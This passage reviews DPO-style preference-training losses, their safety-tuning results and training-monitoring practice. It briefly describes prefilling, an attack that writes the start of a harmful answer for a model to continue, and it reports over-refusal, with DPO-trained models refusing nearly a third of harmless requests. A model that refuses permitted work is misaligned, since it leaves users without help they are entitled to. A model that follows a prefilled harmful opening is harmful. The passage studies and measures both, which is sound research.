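| Loss | Chosen response at −40 | Chosen response at −47 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| DPO with likelihood term, λ = 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 2.13 |
| Budget-controlled, λ = 1, δ = 4 | 0.47 | 1.47 |
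| Budget-controlled, λ = 1, δ = 6 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Once the budget is exceeded, the penalty pushes up the chosen response's probability with a strength of 1, while the DPO gradient's own factor, β · σ(−m), is never above 0.1 at this β. The penalty therefore acts almost like a floor. But it takes effect only after an update has pushed the probability below that floor, so it cannot limit a single oversized step.

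Chen and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on responses that the models had written themselves. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model picked the best responses by comparing them in pairs. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with another language model as judge:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 47.6 | 25.0 |
| DPO | 73.1 | 67.8 |
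| DPO-Positive | 54.2 | 41.3 |
| DPO, budget-controlled | 74.4 | 67.4 |
| SimPO | 85.3 | 61.1 |
| SimPO with likelihood term | 79.7 | 48.6 |
| SimPO, budget-controlled | 85.9 | 65.0 |

DPO-Positive lost most of DPO's improvement on Llama and more than half of it on Mistral. The likelihood term lowered both SimPO scores here, but it raised the SimPO score on Llama from 66.8 to 82.9 when an 8-billion-parameter model picked the pairs instead.

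Budget control hardly changed the DPO scores. With SimPO on Llama, the score was similar and the chosen responses lost less probability. But on another chat test, Arena-Hard, budget control cut the SimPO score on Mistral from 70.8 to 63.1.

Chen and colleagues searched eight learning rates, from 1e-6 to 8e-6, and describe DPO and SimPO without these penalties as extremely sensitive to the learning rate. But they report scores only for the tuned models, so the results do not show at which rates each loss fails. They also plot scores for many combinations of settings and conclude that budget control makes results more stable. That plot mixes changes in the learning rate with changes in β and δ, so it is only indirect evidence that budget control widens the range of safe learning rates.

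### A loss that separates refusal from harmful knowledge

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, stopped comparing the two responses in a pair. Their loss has one term for a refusal y_s and another for a harmful answer y_h:

loss = −log π(y_s | x, h) − (2/β) · log σ( −β · log( π(y_h | x) / π_ref(y_h | x) ) )

The refusal term is ordinary SFT on a refusal that follows h, the opening words of a harmful answer. This teaches the model to stop and refuse even after it has begun to comply. It is a defence against *prefilling*, an attack in which someone writes the start of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. The other term makes the harmful answer less likely, and its effect weakens as that answer's probability falls.

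The argument for separating the terms is that DPO applies the same weight, σ(−m), to both responses. Once the harmful answer has become unlikely enough, the margin m is large and DPO almost stops reinforcing the refusal, even if the refusal has gained little probability. At β = 0.5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, a gap of 10 between the log-ratios cuts the weight from 0.5 to 0.007.

In the dual-objective loss, the refusal term always has a weight of 1. Its gradient shrinks only as the refusal becomes nearly certain, so the loss could teach a model to refuse everything. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues added SFT on harmless requests, which made up 80% of the total loss. A further version gave extra weight to tokens that a safety-trained model makes much more likely than the reference model does, such as "Sorry".

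The method was tested on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Attack success stayed low for all the harmful openings tested, which were 3 to 25 tokens long. All runs used a learning rate of 1e-5, with two examples per step and ten passes through the data. The method worked at this fairly high rate, but its range of safe rates was not compared with DPO's.

### Limiting the influence of a few pairs

A DPO pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88, while one with a margin of +2 has a weight of 0.12. Late in training, a batch can therefore be dominated by a few pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, some of which may be mislabelled. Adam preserves these relative weights, so it does not correct the imbalance.

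Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed *CompassDPO* to limit the influence of such pairs in two ways. For the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly, it mixes the usual loss with the loss for swapped labels:

mixed loss = −(1 − w) · log σ(m) − w · log σ(−m)

At a margin of −2, a w of 0.3 reduces the push by about a third, and a w of 1 reverses it. CompassDPO caps the average w in a batch at 0.3 and keeps w at zero for the first 30% of training, when margins are unreliable. It also lowers losses above the 70th percentile of each batch part of the way to that percentile, which shrinks their gradients.

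After training on a safety dataset, the models responded to harmful test prompts. The table shows the percentage of responses that a safety classifier rated unsafe. Dr.DPO is an earlier method for noisy preference data.

| Model and training data | DPO | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original labels | 26.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original labels | 20.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B, original labels | 57.1 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
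| Pythia-2.8B, 30% of labels flipped | 69.1 | 32.0 | 22.1 |

CompassDPO was much safer than DPO by this measure, but on the two larger models it performed about as well as Dr.DPO. Its advantage was clearest with flipped labels. On Llama-3.2-3B, it led to more refusals of harmless requests than DPO, though fewer than Dr.DPO. Liu and colleagues also tried removing the high-loss pairs from each update. The model became slightly safer, but it lost general ability and refused more harmless requests, so those pairs evidently contained useful information.

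Liu and colleagues trained all the preference methods at a learning rate of 5e-7. DPO reduced Pythia's unsafe responses only from 73.3% to 57.1%, which could mean that it was learning too slowly. A higher rate might have narrowed the gap with CompassDPO or damaged the model. They varied the batch size instead of the learning rate, and CompassDPO did better than DPO at every size.

The evidence that CompassDPO prevents a few pairs from dominating the gradient is also weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues plotted each pair's share over three passes through the data for DPO but only one for CompassDPO, so some of the difference may come from the longer DPO run.

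### Balancing safety against over-refusal

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) designed *Suan* to make models safer without making them refuse harmless requests or write worse answers. The loss is

loss = −log σ( log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) + τ ) + β · Σ log cosh( ½ · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) )

The sum, which covers both responses, is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows if either response becomes more or less likely. The preference term contains no reference model, so it weakens once the policy itself clearly favours the chosen response. At the recommended τ of 1, the term's weight is only 0.018 when the chosen response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one.

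At β = 0.1, the penalty's pull on each response never exceeds 0.05. That is enough to outweigh the preference term once the policy has learned a pair. But if the chosen response starts out far less likely than the rejected one, the preference term's weight stays near 1 until the policy has almost closed the gap, and the penalty has little effect until then.

Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight base models, first with SFT on general instructions and then on safety preferences. One of their comparison methods was IPO, a variant of DPO that trains the gap between the log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of letting it grow without limit. The table gives averages over the eight models:

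| Method | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Answer quality (1–5) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.3 | 59.0% |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.9 | 54.6% |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.3 | 58.3% |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.4 | 57.7% |

DPO was the safest of these methods but refused almost a third of the harmless requests. Suan kept most of the safety improvement while refusing far fewer harmless requests.

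Every run used QLoRA with a peak learning rate of 2e-4, four times the highest rate in the published recipes compared earlier. Part of DPO's over-refusal could come from a rate that was too high for it. Suan did well at the same rate, which is promising, but it would take a DPO run at a lower rate to tell whether the loss or the learning rate caused the difference. Cherednichenko and Klypa also tuned τ and β for Suan on some of the tests used in the final comparison, but left DPO at its default settings.

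In tests of different β values on Llama-3.1-8B, the quality of DPO's answers collapsed at β = 0.01, while Suan did well at every value tested. The comparison is uneven, because β scales the whole margin in DPO but only the penalty in Suan.

### A lower learning rate before DPO

DPO's results also depend on the SFT stage that comes before it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, reduced the learning rate for SFT and left DPO's settings as they were. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the length of the answers:

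| Stage | Llama-3-8B, SFT at 2e-5 | Llama-3-8B, SFT at 5e-6 | Mistral-7B, SFT at 2e-5 | Mistral-7B, SFT at 1e-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| After DPO | 17.3 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 21.5 |

The lower rate made little difference immediately after SFT but a larger one after DPO. On Arena-Hard, the Mistral score after DPO rose from 11.7 to 21.6. With SimPO instead of DPO, the score fell from 22.6 to 14.9, so the benefit may not extend to every preference method.

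Wang and colleagues explain the improvement by deriving SFT from an objective that includes a KL penalty. In ordinary SFT, the part of the penalty that refers to the original model has no gradient, so nothing holds the policy near that model. A lower learning rate limits how far the policy moves. They also tried SFT losses in which the penalty does have a gradient. With one of these losses, the Llama model scored lower after SFT, at 5.1, but slightly higher after DPO, at 20.1. Choosing the SFT checkpoint with the best score may therefore not produce the best model after DPO.

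Wang and colleagues trained the models with lower SFT learning rates themselves but used publicly released checkpoints for the rate of 2e-5, so differences in training software could account for some of the improvement. They also tried only one lower SFT rate for each model and did not vary DPO's learning rate, so the experiment does not show whether lowering the SFT rate allows DPO to use a higher learning rate without collapsing.

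### Combining SFT and DPO in a bilevel method

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, also argue that DPO is sensitive to its starting point. They asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12, sampled 500 responses, and trained the model with DPO on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the response that was originally most likely. That response became more likely too. If such a response is wrong, DPO can reinforce an error from the SFT stage even though the error never appears in the preference data.

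Their analysis starts from the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Let a be the gradient for the chosen response and b the gradient for the rejected one. With plain gradient descent, one small step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

chosen: c · ( ‖a‖² − a·b )

rejected: c · ( a·b − ‖b‖² )

where c = η · β · σ(−m) and η is the learning rate. If a = (1, 0) and b = (2, 1), then ‖a‖² is 1, a·b is 2 and ‖b‖² is 5. The chosen response's log-probability changes by −c and the rejected one's by −3c, so both responses become less likely.

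The chosen response is certain to gain from such a step if a is longer than b. Jian and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the DPO loss:

γ · max( 0, ‖b‖ − ‖a‖ )

They combine this with SFT in a *bilevel* problem, which nests one optimisation inside another. The inner problem is SFT, which supplies a good starting point, and the outer problem is DPO with the penalty. They report higher reasoning accuracy than with standard DPO.

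A drawback of the penalty is that the rejected response can also gain probability when a is long and b is short. Like Ren and Sutherland's formula, these formulas hold only for small steps. Better accuracy does not by itself show that the method tolerates high learning rates.

### Why the loss can fall while the model gets worse

Subtracting the rejected response's change from the chosen response's gives the change in the gap between them:

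c · ‖a − b‖²

This is never negative, so a small enough step of plain gradient descent on one pair widens the margin and lowers the loss whenever the two gradients differ, even if the chosen response becomes less likely. In the example, the gap widens by 2c while both responses lose probability. The loss also does not measure damage on other prompts.

Jian and colleagues make the stronger claim that the chosen response's probability always changes more favourably than the rejected one's in absolute terms. This is not true in general. In the earlier three-response worked example, the chosen response's probability fell by 0.228 between 10 and 20 units of movement, while the rejected one's fell by only 0.175. The margin still grew because the ratio of the chosen probability to the rejected one grew, so a growing margin is evidence only about that ratio.

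The loss is still worth recording because if it rises sharply or swings up and down, the steps may be too large. A smooth decline shows that training is separating the preferred response from the rejected one in each pair, but a developer needs other measurements to tell whether the model still works.

### What to monitor

A developer can measure the chosen response's log-probability on held-out pairs throughout training. A steady decline is not necessarily a problem, as Razin and colleagues' filtered runs showed. Chen and colleagues found that AlpacaEval scores first rose and later fell as the chosen responses lost probability. A sudden drop is more worrying, because Xu and colleagues saw one in the runs that collapsed. No single threshold fits every model, partly because long responses lose more log-probability than short ones for the same drop per token.

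Many training programs report the average implicit reward of the chosen responses. A negative value means that these responses have, on average, become less likely than under the reference model. This happened in both of Tang's damaged runs, but it also happens in successful ones, so it is a reason to inspect the run, but not to stop it automatically. The reward is β times the log-ratio, so a reward of −0.5 corresponds to a log-ratio of −5 at β = 0.1 and −50 at β = 0.01. Runs with different values of β are therefore easier to compare by their log-ratios.

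Developers can record the gradient norm before any clipping. Because Adam rescales the gradient, this norm does not measure how far the weights move, so developers should also save the weights at intervals and measure the distance between successive versions. Spikes in either measurement suggest sudden instability, while a large total distance that builds up steadily suggests gradual drift.

**Sampled text.** The most direct way to detect incoherence is to read responses to the same prompts at every checkpoint. Some prompts should be unlike the preference data, and the model should be allowed to give long answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa give an example from a DPO-trained model that was asked how to create a harmless virus for teaching purposes. The model refused and then repeated the same two sentences word for word, but a count of refusals would have recorded this as an ordinary refusal.

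Tests of refusal and over-refusal need separate sets of harmful and harmless requests, with a coherence check on the responses to both. Cherednichenko and Klypa warned that the attack success rate was no longer a useful measure of safety when the DPO model's answers collapsed at β = 0.01.

### Choosing between two checkpoints

The following numbers are invented. A developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, with β = 0.1, and saves checkpoints after 200 and 400 steps:

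| Measurement | Before DPO | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss on held-out pairs | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Preference margin | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Chosen reward | 0 | −0.1 | −1.2 |
| Average log-probability of chosen responses | −120 | −121 | −132 |
| Harmful requests refused, out of 100 | 80 | 90 | 97 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 100 | 4 | 6 | 31 |
| Coherent long answers, out of 50 | 50 | 49 | 38 |
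| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 52% | 52% | 37% |

The developer should choose step 200, although the loss, the margin and the refusal rate are all better at step 400. The step 400 model refuses almost a third of harmless requests, writes incoherent text in 12 of 50 long answers and has lost 15 points in mathematics. The chosen reward is negative at both checkpoints, so its sign alone could not show which one to choose.

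Setting minimum requirements before training makes the choice of checkpoint less arbitrary. The developer might allow at most 10 refusals of harmless requests and a loss of at most 2 points in mathematics, and require at least 48 coherent answers out of 50. The developer then picks the passing checkpoint that refuses the most harmful requests. Here only the checkpoint at step 200 passes. It should then be tested on new prompts, because the best score among several checkpoints tends to be partly due to luck on the original set.

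Stopping at step 200 saves a usable model but does not show that the learning rate was safe. The developer could repeat the run at half the rate for 800 steps, the test described earlier for telling drift from overshoot. The result would help the developer decide whether to train for less time or at a lower rate.
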